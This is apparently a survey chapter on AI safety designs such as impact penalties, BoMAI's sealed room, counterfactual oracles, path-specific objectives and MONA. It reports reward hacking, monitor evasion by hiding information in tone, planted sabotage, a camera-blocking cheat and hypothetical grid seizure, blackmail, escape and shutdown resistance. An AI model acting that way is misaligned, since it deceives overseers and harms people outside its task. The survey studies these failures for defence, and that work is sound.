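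The larger tests used *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a suite by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. A SafeLife level has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) addressed this problem using SafeLife. Its agents earned points for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Side effects were disturbances to green patterns, measured against what the patterns would have done if left alone, and they did not affect the reward.

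The agent had a single auxiliary reward. A small neural network trained on 100,000 steps of random wandering compressed the screen into one number, which served as that reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to maximize it, and the remaining 3.9 million learning the real task with the penalty on. Compared with the same algorithm without a penalty, AUP caused 27.8% of the side effects in the simplest task and earned slightly more reward. In a task where new cells kept appearing at random, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward. In a more crowded version of the simplest task, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. In the cell-removing task, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects.

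A cruder method, which penalized every cell that differed from the start, did better on side effects in the last two tasks. But it always earned less reward than AUP, and where cells appeared at random it usually earned none. Raising AUP's penalty weight, λ, well above its normal final value of 0.1 made the agent more cautious, and eventually it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues scored the agents on the same levels they had trained them on. They were surprised that using four or eight auxiliary rewards didn't improve on using one. AUP worked to some degree in a complicated world, but it isn't clear that it worked for the reason its inventors had in mind. They suspect that the penalty may also have helped the agents learn the task faster.

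### Putting reversibility above the task

All these methods let the agent trade off damage against reward at a fixed rate. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead ranks the agent's aims. Deferring to people comes first, then keeping the off-switch within their reach, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and, last, doing the task. The agent still maximizes a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, but the weights are so far apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for violating a higher-ranked aim.

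The fourth term is a version of AUP for agents that can't see everything. The agent has a probability distribution over possible states. For each of k auxiliary utilities uᵢ, it compares the expected value under its current beliefs, b, with the expected value under the beliefs it predicts after acting, b′:

U₄ = −(1/k) Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|.

Nayebi studies a game in which an assistant can act at once, propose an action and wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Nayebi proves that in one round of this game, the assistant's best policy is always to wait, to leave the switch working, to tell the truth and to keep U₄ at zero, and only then to pursue the task. If the assistant has learned its five terms imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the size of those errors.

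A further theorem covers many rounds, but its conditions are very restrictive. Let M be the sum of the first four weights plus the largest weighted task reward. Each of the agent's safety margins has to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is its discount on future rounds. The margin for the fourth term is at most α₄, while M is more than 4α₄, because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. So γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/8, and γ less than 1/9, which means the agent gives each round less than a ninth of the weight of the one before. Raising all the weights together doesn't help, because M rises with them. The condition is there because an agent that cares about the future might accept one violation now to prevent several later. But it means the theorem doesn't cover agents that plan far ahead, which impact penalties were invented for.

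Strict ranking can also keep an agent from doing its task, even where the proof holds. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a large reward for making an omelette to outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs. An agent that ranks reversibility above the task would choose whatever breaks the fewest eggs, so it probably wouldn't make the omelette. Nayebi's main text gives proofs but no experiments. It describes the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating the five terms accurately. For the fourth term, that includes the old problem of measuring impact.

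### Adjusting the penalty as the agent works

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the trade-off between task and penalty but don't fix the price in advance. They also replace AUP's auxiliary tasks with overseers, which can be smaller AI models, simple rules or anything else that gives an action a numerical score. If qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, the penalty for action a in state s is

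Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

The agent picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a). It then finds out how bad the result was, as a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the average loss the designer will accept and η controls the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a clean step lowers it by 0.015, so 19 clean steps cancel one violation, which gives a rate of one violation in 20 steps.

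The proof makes this exact. The total rise in λ is η times the amount by which losses have exceeded the target. But λ can't rise far beyond the level λ̄ at which the agent always chooses the baseline action, because that action never causes a loss. If λ starts at λ₀, the average loss over n steps is therefore at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n.

The second part shrinks towards zero as n grows. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, which is a much stronger guarantee than earlier work on AUP could give. It assumes that the baseline action is always safe, that the agent observes its losses, and that every other action has a penalty above zero. Noisy or late reports of losses weaken the bound only gradually.

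The experiment used 300 real software bugs from a standard benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each bug, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, it had secret instructions to plant a security hole in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each reviewed the patches with only four random files from the project for context. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0% of the bugs and let in a planted hole 55.0% of the time. Always choosing the low-effort baseline solved 12.0% and let in none. With a target of 5%, the method let in holes 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3% of the bugs. With a target of 25%, it let in holes 21.0% of the time and solved 19.7%.

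So the violation rates stay near or below their targets, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. Someone who knew the two extremes could toss a weighted coin, choosing the thorough patch 9% of the time and the baseline otherwise. On average, that would also let in holes 5% of the time, and it would solve 13.5% of the bugs, compared with 14.3% for the method, a difference of two or three bugs out of 300. Unlike the coin, though, the method can adapt. When the rate of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through a run, the method let in holes 6.1% of the time against a target of 5%, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold let them in 18.2% of the time.

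In a text adventure game with labels for unethical acts, an unconstrained agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5%. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the agent scored about as many points. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2% and the score was noticeably lower. The game has no "do nothing" option, so Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest violations as the baseline. This makes the setting easier than most, because the system can identify a nearly harmless choice before it acts.

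Overman and Bayati also compared their method with fixed-weight AUP in a gridworld where wildlife is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. On a sample summer walk of 70 steps, the fixed-weight agent did more harm than the adaptive one (88 against 61) and spent longer standing still. In winter it did less harm (19 against 55) but visited only 19 squares, while the adaptive agent visited 36. Over the two walks together, the adaptive agent did slightly more harm. Overman and Bayati think it made the right trade-off in winter, when a step usually harms fewer animals. But their loss function counts only whether a step harmed anything, so a step that harms one animal counts the same as a step that harms ten.

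The penalty in this method measures how differently the overseers rate an action from the baseline, rather than how much the action changes the world. An effect that none of them notices therefore isn't penalized unless it later shows up as a loss. The guarantee also concerns an average, so an agent with a target of 1% could make one fatal mistake in its first hundred decisions and still be on target. Overman and Bayati say that the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes and should be combined with monitoring of individual actions.

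## Objectives confined to a room, an episode or a causal path

An impact penalty makes an agent's score depend on the world outside its task, while other designs try to remove that dependence. A designer can end the agent's work before anything outside the task could affect its rewards, or exclude from the score any effect that occurs through a particular causal path.

Most of these designs use reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives numerical rewards and learns to act to get more of them. A very capable agent might conclude that the surest way to get high rewards is to seize control of whatever supplies them and stop people from interfering. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that is meant to have no reason to do this, even if it knew exactly how.

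### A room whose door ends the episode

The agent is called BoMAI, short for boxed myopic artificial intelligence. "Myopic" means that it counts only near-term rewards. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI can act only by printing text to the screen. The operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The computer has no connection to the outside, and no information can leave the room while the door is shut.

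BoMAI works in episodes of m steps. At step j it chooses its output to maximize the expected value of

rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ,

the rewards for the rest of that episode. Rewards in later episodes count for nothing. If the operator presses the button to leave, the computer first ends the episode, with a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and only then does the door open.

Suppose the operator asks for a cancer treatment, and BoMAI considers adding some advice that would lead the operator to build it a robot army. The operator would have to leave the room to build one. By then, BoMAI would already have received every reward it was trying to maximize. A causal diagram, with an arrow wherever one thing directly influences another, makes the same point:

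BoMAI's output → events in the room → this episode's rewards

events in the room → outside world → next episode's rewards

An agent has a reason to influence something only if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximize. BoMAI tries to maximize only the current episode's rewards, and no causal path runs from its output through the outside world to those rewards. Such a path does reach the next episode's rewards, but they aren't part of its objective. BoMAI may still have a reason to seek power inside the room, for example by influencing the operator's opinion of its answers.

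The design needs both the sealed room and the short-term goal. An agent with an hour-long goal and an internet connection could recruit help within the hour. An agent in a sealed room that cared about next year's rewards would have a reason to persuade someone to let it out. Bostrom thought an agent might build defences around its one small space, but these would come too late to help BoMAI.

To learn to do something useful, BoMAI sometimes asks a human mentor to choose its outputs for a whole episode. It is more likely to ask when it expects to learn more from doing so. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking falls towards zero, and that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would.

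### Rewards in the computer's memory

The causal diagram describes the real world, but BoMAI plans with its own learned model of the world. Cohen and colleagues point out that a dangerous model fits everything BoMAI has seen as well as the correct one does, as long as nobody has tampered with the computer's memory. In the correct model, the reward is the number the operator enters, while in the dangerous one it is whatever number the memory holds for that step, even if somebody changes it later.

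An agent that believed the rival model might trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that ended with a machine overwriting the memory cell with a 1, so the outside world would matter to the agent after all. The end of an episode was supposed to fix the agent's rewards permanently, but they are stored in silicon, which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, call "a famously mutable substrate", and could be changed later.

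Past data can't settle which model is right, so the remedy is to make BoMAI start out with a strong bias against the rival. Each of its world-models is a program that reads BoMAI's outputs and predicts the replies and rewards. While the program is predicting an episode, it can use only a limited number of memory cells, ℓ. Between episodes it has unlimited memory. The prior weight of a model, meaning its weight before any evidence comes in, is proportional to

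β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

A program for the correct model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and then, once the episode is over, work out what happened there, because events outside can't affect the rewards. A program for the rival model should need more memory, because it has to predict what the operator will do after leaving, and what will happen to the memory cell, before it can output the reward.

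If β is 0.1 and the rival needs 20 more cells, it starts with 10⁻²⁰ times the weight of the correct model, other things being equal. Both models make the same predictions about what BoMAI sees, so later evidence doesn't change this ratio. BoMAI plans with the single most probable model, so it never uses the rival.

A program can store information in its internal states as well as in its memory cells, and doubling the number of states is as good as adding one memory cell. The 2021 version of the prior closes this loophole by counting S states as log₂ S extra cells.

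### The Eventual Benignity theorem

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if what it treats as reward doesn't depend on any outside event affected by BoMAI's actions in the same episode. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that any non-benign model that predicts the results of BoMAI's actual behaviour accurately enough needs more memory within an episode than a perfectly accurate model does.

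The Eventual Benignity theorem then states that

P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI's model is always benign) → 1 as β → 0.

The proof is short. With enough experience, BoMAI's most probable model predicts the results of its behaviour as accurately as we like. If β is small enough, that model will probably also end up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. By the assumption, an accurate model that wasn't benign would need more memory than that, so the model must be benign.

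The main remaining difficulty is the assumption that modelling a room and the world around it takes more memory than modelling the room alone. This is plausible, because there is more to keep track of, but the direct evidence is thin. On a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks, Cohen and colleagues found that agents with above-median scores used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea that bigger systems take more memory to model, but those agents were not in sealed rooms and had no rival theories about where their rewards came from.

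A very small β penalizes memory use so heavily that the true model, which also uses a good deal of memory, gets a tiny prior weight. The proof's upper bound on how much BoMAI consults its mentor is inversely proportional to that weight, so a designer who wants more certainty that BoMAI is benign may have to let it consult the mentor for much longer.

The theorem doesn't establish when the safe period begins. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn very early, perhaps from the mentor's episodes, that opening the door ends its rewards, and that it would learn this long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This seems likely, but they don't prove it. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, so it gives no guarantee if an early scheme succeeds.

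Even a benign BoMAI would choose its answers to convince the operator, so they would be correct only to the extent that the operator could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Cohen and colleagues think people could address this problem by trial and error, since a deceptive answer from an unambitious agent is not a catastrophe. In their example, operators discover that an earlier solution was faulty, return to the room with a new proposal, and ask BoMAI for the best argument that the proposal will fail. This makes them better judges of the proposal.

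Cohen and colleagues' optimism depends on what people do with a wrong answer after leaving the room. If BoMAI recommends a drug that causes harm ten years later, it had no incentive to cause or prevent that harm. It might also try blackmail, threatening damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can affect the outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing. That works, but if the operator doesn't know which piece of advice would carry out the threat, doing nothing means discarding all of BoMAI's advice.

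Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternative worlds. Its inventors hope that designers can reuse its room, episodes and prior once they have a practical general intelligence to confine.

### Answers scored when nobody reads them

BoMAI's operator reads every answer before rewarding it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes an oracle that gets rewards only for answers that people never read.

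*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that an oracle rewarded for making true predictions may phrase its answer so that the answer itself brings about the predicted event. But people who ask about future dangers usually want a warning that turns out to be false because they acted on it.

The counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle writes down its answer, o, to a question about some future quantity F, such as a company's profit.
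2. With a small probability, an "erasure" event E hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

Suppose the reward after an erasure is −(F − o)². The oracle's expected reward is

P(E) × E[−(F − o)² | E] = −P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (E[F | E] − o)²].

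When E happens, nobody has seen o, so o can't affect F. The oracle therefore can't change the variance, and it does best by answering o = E[F | E], which makes the last term zero. This is its honest expectation of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. The probability of erasure multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't change the best answer, however small it is. The oracle gets no reward if anyone reads its answer, so it would gain nothing from an answer that manipulated readers into releasing it.

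Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero only when nobody saw its predictions.

Its designers wanted the remaining error. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best to predict 10.5 for the same company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be perfectly accurate because publishing it would make it true.

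A counterfactual oracle can answer only questions that somebody will settle without its help. If people ask whether a treatment works and the answer is erased, they still have to test the treatment, or the oracle has nothing to learn from. It learns only from erased answers, so at a 1% erasure rate it learns from about one question in a hundred. People also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might predict this and base its answer on a world in which people act on the second one's answer. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the erasures happen only in the imaginary world the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every real answer.

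Armstrong and O'Rourke have another design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe. It also needs short episodes. An oracle that aimed to maximize its reward across many questions could spell out a dangerous message piece by piece, even if every piece was on the list. Two oracles could do the same together. Suppose people consider messages of up to five bits safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the full answer needs ten bits. People could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest, but only if they can check the first oracle's answer, give it its reward and shut it down before starting the second.

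### Removing an arrow

The counterfactual oracle's objective excludes one causal route to a correct prediction, which is influencing the people who read it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize this to any part of the world that designers would rather an agent didn't use to reach its goal. They call such a part "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. Their examples include people's political beliefs. A designer may not know which beliefs an AI should encourage, and may think it wrong to encourage any, but can still try to give the AI no reason to change them.

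In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gets it there late, for a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. The agent can barge the person into the water and then walk through. Its plan affects the reward by two routes:

plan → route taken → reward

plan → person's position → reward

An ordinary agent has a reason to control the person's position, because that position lies on a chain of arrows from the plan to the reward. A path-specific objective removes the arrow from the plan to the person's position. To score a plan, the agent works out where the person would be under some default behaviour, such as taking the long way. It then calculates the reward the plan would earn if the person were there, regardless of how the plan would actually affect their position.

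| Plan | Where the person ends up | Ordinary reward | Reward with the person still on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | on the path | 1 | 1 |
| Try the short way | on the path | 0 | 0 |
| Barge, then take the short way | in the river | 10 | 0 |

The ordinary agent barges. With the arrow removed, barging earns nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent notices and takes the short way, because the person's position at the start of its new plan is now "in the river". Farquhar and colleagues consider this a good feature in many cases, since the agent still responds to the world without using the person as a means to an end. (A rescue would need a reward of its own.)

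In this case the designer could have penalized barging, but the method is for cases where nobody can say what the penalty should be. Unlike an impact penalty, which gives the agent a reason to keep the person where they are, a path-specific objective leaves the agent indifferent to where the person ends up. If the quickest way to the ice cream involved knocking people into the river, and their being there didn't affect the reward, the agent would have no reason to avoid them.

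For that reason, the method is safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do it much harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences from many directions. But they cannot prove that anything is stable, and they note that several earlier methods depend on the same unstated assumption.

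One test of path-specific objectives used a simulated system that recommends articles. Users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw, so the system could earn more clicks by making their tastes narrower and easier to predict. A path-specific objective, which scored the system as if it had no effect on users' tastes, slowed the drift in their preferences without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. Preferences still drifted because good recommendations showed users more of what they already liked, which made them like it more, and even random recommendations changed preferences a little.

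The designer also has to estimate what would have happened to the delicate variable under the default behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues tried simulating a default policy, applying a rule for how tastes normally change, and holding tastes fixed at their starting values. All three methods worked about equally well in the simulation. In general, a designer can't identify these path-specific effects over more than one step from experiments alone, and needs further assumptions or a good simulator. Unlike with an impact penalty, the designer also has to know in advance which variables are delicate.

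### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

BoMAI's short episodes would seriously limit an agent that has to work on a project for weeks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, try to keep the safety of a short horizon while still producing agents that act with the future in mind. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

It addresses reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward by doing something its designers would not want if they understood it. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent needs at least two steps that only work together. For example, it might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have detected. People may not notice this, because each step can look innocent.

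Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose action i to maximize

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

so an early action can earn credit for a reward that comes much later. MONA trains it to maximize only

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take a step that pays off next month, provided the overseer can see why the step is a good idea. But disabling a sensor earns no credit for what the agent later gets away with.

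Farquhar and colleagues prove this from the causal diagram, using the same rule about chains of arrows. An agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while an agent under MONA has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. MONA does not remove the agent's incentive to make the overseer think too well of the current action.

They compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In each comparison, both agents received the same feedback, and the only difference was whether later rewards could influence the training of earlier steps.

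In the first setting, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a coding problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem well. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, for instance a set that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer, which makes the set-up somewhat artificial.

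In the loan setting, a model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than was possible without information about nationality, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor that checked for it. The model conveyed nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's decisions got much worse, while those of the MONA model hardly changed.

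In one run of this experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information, which cast doubt on the obvious explanation. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, and so found the hidden method first.

The last setting was a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, where an agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent can cheat by pushing one box in front of the camera and then pushing both boxes into the hole. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized one step at a time pushed in a single box, while agents with long enough horizons learned to block the camera. With less accurate approval, agents needed a longer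 horizon to complete the task at all, but the researchers could still find one that was long enough to complete the task and too short to learn to cheat.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA works only if the overseer judges an action by whether it seems a good idea, without looking at how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on outcomes in the loan setting. They had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the resulting score as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because that led the frozen copy to better decisions.

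More sophisticated overseers can also bring the problem back. If the overseer relies on a prediction market, the traders might notice the hidden signal in a summary and predict a high score without giving a reason. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why its predicted score was high. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and bases approval on it has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

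The steps also have to be small enough for the overseer to judge. In the programming setting, a model could cheat in a single step by writing a program that recognizes the expected tests and prints stored answers, and MONA does not protect against this. A very capable agent might be able to do serious harm in one step, so the steps might have to be very short.

Even perfect short-sighted optimization can produce a long-term scheme by luck, if the action that looks best now is also the scheme's first move. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step example in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. So a longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward, and they could not prove that a short one rules out a particular class of hacks. They think an agent is much less likely to stumble on a good hack than to find one by deliberate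 search. They also acknowledge Richard Ngo's objection that a model trained short-sightedly might still learn to plan ahead on its own, and a trained model might care about things beyond the episode whatever its rewards were.

### What short-sightedness costs

An agent that learns only plans people can understand will miss good plans they can't understand, as well as bad ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because no human overseer would have approved of it beforehand.

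In theory, MONA could reduce performance only slightly. If the overseer's approval equals the true future value of each action under optimal play, an agent that optimizes one step at a time also plays optimally. If approval instead equals the value that a human expert would go on to achieve after the action, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, so it does at least as well as the expert and can do better. MONA could therefore produce agents that are better than people at a task, though they would usually get less reward than agents trained in the ordinary way.

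In early 2025, when agents were considerably weaker than they are now, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for existing systems. They advised developers to monitor for reward hacking and correct it, but warned against using a monitor's verdicts as rewards in ordinary training, because an agent might learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving well. For example, an agent that had learned to make money by sending malicious emails might learn to compress the code in them so that a scanner didn't recognize it. A MONA agent would have no reason to compress the code, because doing so wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer.

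The evidence for MONA comes from small experiments, two of them with only two steps per episode. In a further experiment by the same researchers, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding information about their limits in the bids, but they always went back to competing. The experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training produced no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

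*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the gridworld results. In the data released with the original paper, a neural network under ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. Under MONA, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath reran the simpler version of the experiment but took these neural-network figures from the original data, so they are not an independent replication.

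The original agents got their approval from a perfect formula, which no real overseer would have. Heath replaced it with two simple classifiers trained on examples. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other whether it would lead to cheating. The approval was the difference between their predictions. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

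This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. With a million steps, it might have learned either to do the task properly or to block the camera.

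## Whether effects stay inside the boundary

A goal that counts only what happens in one place doesn't keep an agent in that place. BoMAI stays in its room because opening the door ends its rewards, but most useful work happens in buildings connected to roads, pipes and power lines. An agent working in one of these buildings may use the outside world to achieve its goal inside, and it gives no weight to the damage it does outside.

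### The warehouse

Suppose an AI runs a warehouse, and its utility is 1 if every order up to Friday evening goes out on time and 0 otherwise. Ordinary work succeeds with probability 0.990, and most of the remaining risk comes from power cuts. If the AI seized the region's power grid and kept the warehouse supplied while other customers went short, the probability would rise to 0.999. The AI therefore seizes the grid, because nothing outside the warehouse affects its utility, including a hospital losing power.

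An AI can also damage things it has no use for. It might dump used coolant into a river simply because the river is nearby. A private generator that never failed would remove the AI's reason to seize the grid, but the coolant would still go into the river. A large enough penalty for damage outside the boundary could in principle prevent both. To protect the grid, the penalty would have to exceed 0.009.

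Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version of this in their model of a universe divided into regions. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, can take resources from it without a net loss of resources, and can use them to reach a better outcome elsewhere than it could reach without them. Then every optimal plan interferes with that region. If the agent cares slightly about the region, so that the region's condition can change its utility by at most Δ, it still interferes whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ.

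In the toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to the region where people live, and there are enough 0s to convert elsewhere, it burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If it cares about the region, the agent fills it with 1s and burns almost everything else, which is no better for people who wanted some other pattern.

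In the model, a powerful AI trades with people only as long as trade brings in more than force would, which weakens the suggestion that AIs will trade with us because trade is profitable. A maximizer would also take the energy of both space and the Earth, unless stripping the Earth used more resources than it yielded, so it wouldn't necessarily leave us alone, as some suggest, just because space contains so much more energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent always finds the best plan, so the model can't be used to predict when a less capable one would start to behave like this.

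Even an AI whose objective is limited to a chessboard may act beyond it. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro warns that a carelessly designed chess robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

### What an objective leaves out

Russell (2014) observes in *Of myths and moonshine* that an optimizer will often set variables that its objective omits to extreme values. Scarce resources make this worse, because the optimizer may take what it needs from anything the objective leaves out.

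Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this with a website whose owners care about advertising revenue (a), the quality of engagement (b), the diversity of content (c) and the well-being of the community (d). The true utility is a + b + c + d, and limited space and attention require that

a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 100.

Suppose the site starts with a and b at 2 and c and d at 6, for a total of 16. An AI that maximizes a + b raises each to about 7.1, which leaves nothing for c and d, and the total falls to 14.1. If the AI had to hold c and d at 6, it could still raise a and b to about 3.7 each, and the total would rise to 19.5.

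Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed objective that omits something people care about eventually leaves them worse off. The main conditions are that one thing can't keep improving without another getting worse, and that at least one of the omitted things can become bad enough. Holding the omitted things constant solves the problem in their model, but they consider this hard in practice because there are presumably many such things and nobody knows all of them. Even knowing everything people care about might not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) identifies conditions under which an agent can cause a catastrophe even though it cares about all the same attributes as people do.

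Shipping a warehouse's orders on time is a much more ordinary target than maximising revenue. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's observation isn't obviously true when an AI only has to bring variables to plausible values, but that making an outcome more certain can be dangerous too. The warehouse AI goes to extremes because it is trying to make an ordinary week more certain.

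Thorstad objects that such arguments move too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent would do. Most people could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. This criticism is reasonable for predictions about AIs in general, since training may give them many concerns besides the task. It is less reassuring about the warehouse AI, because a goal confined to the warehouse leaves out the concerns that stop people from robbing banks.

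### What the deadline does

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* mentions agents that care only about the near future as a possible exception to the rule that utility maximizers want to control everything. The Friday deadline removes some of the warehouse AI's reasons for seeking power. It has no reason to keep control of the grid over the weekend or to resist being switched off on Saturday.

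An AI whose objective covers a power grid's performance only through Friday has no reason to leave the grid in working order. If it overloads the transformers all week and they burn out on Saturday, the damage doesn't count against its objective.

The deadline also removes a reason for restraint, so a shorter horizon can make an AI more reckless in the time it has. An AI that had to run the warehouse for years would need the electricity company's cooperation next month, and might worry about how people would respond to a theft. An AI whose objective counts nothing after Friday can ignore any reprisal on Saturday.

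### When every action gets the same penalty

An impact penalty is the obvious way to make the hospital's power cut count. But a crude penalty may not affect the AI's choice at all. Suppose that R, the measure of impact in u − μR, is the number of variables in the world that the AI's action affects. Yudkowsky points out that even twitching a thumb has tiny gravitational effects that will eventually reach atoms on the other side of the galaxy. Every action therefore affects everything in its future light cone. If that amounts to N variables, the expected scores are

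- 0.990 − μN for ordinary work
- 0.999 − μN for seizing the grid

and the difference is still 0.009. The penalty has saturated, meaning that it is already at its maximum whatever the agent does.

Testing might not reveal this. An AI with a simple picture of the world might think that moving a forklift affects only the forklift and a few boxes, so the penalty would steer it towards careful plans. If it later learned enough physics to see that everything affects everything, the penalty would no longer steer it towards those plans. Yudkowsky warns that by then the AI might also be too intelligent for people to shut down.

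Designers could instead measure how much each variable changes, for example by adding up how far every atom is from where it would have been if the AI had done nothing. But weather is chaotic, so a slight disturbance grows until the whole atmosphere is different. Driving a forklift across the yard will eventually leave almost every air molecule far from where it would have been. Deliberately steering a hurricane towards a city might not move them much further. If so, the AI would incur nearly the same penalty either way, and the penalty would do little to deter it from choosing the weather it wants.

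A strict impact measure can also reward an AI for interfering with the world, if the AI can lower its penalty by making the world match the one in which it did nothing. Such an AI has a reason to build a weather-control system so that its next job won't disturb the air. It might also alter its programmers' minds so that they do whatever they would have done without it. In the most extreme case, it spreads across galaxies to keep matter on its original course.

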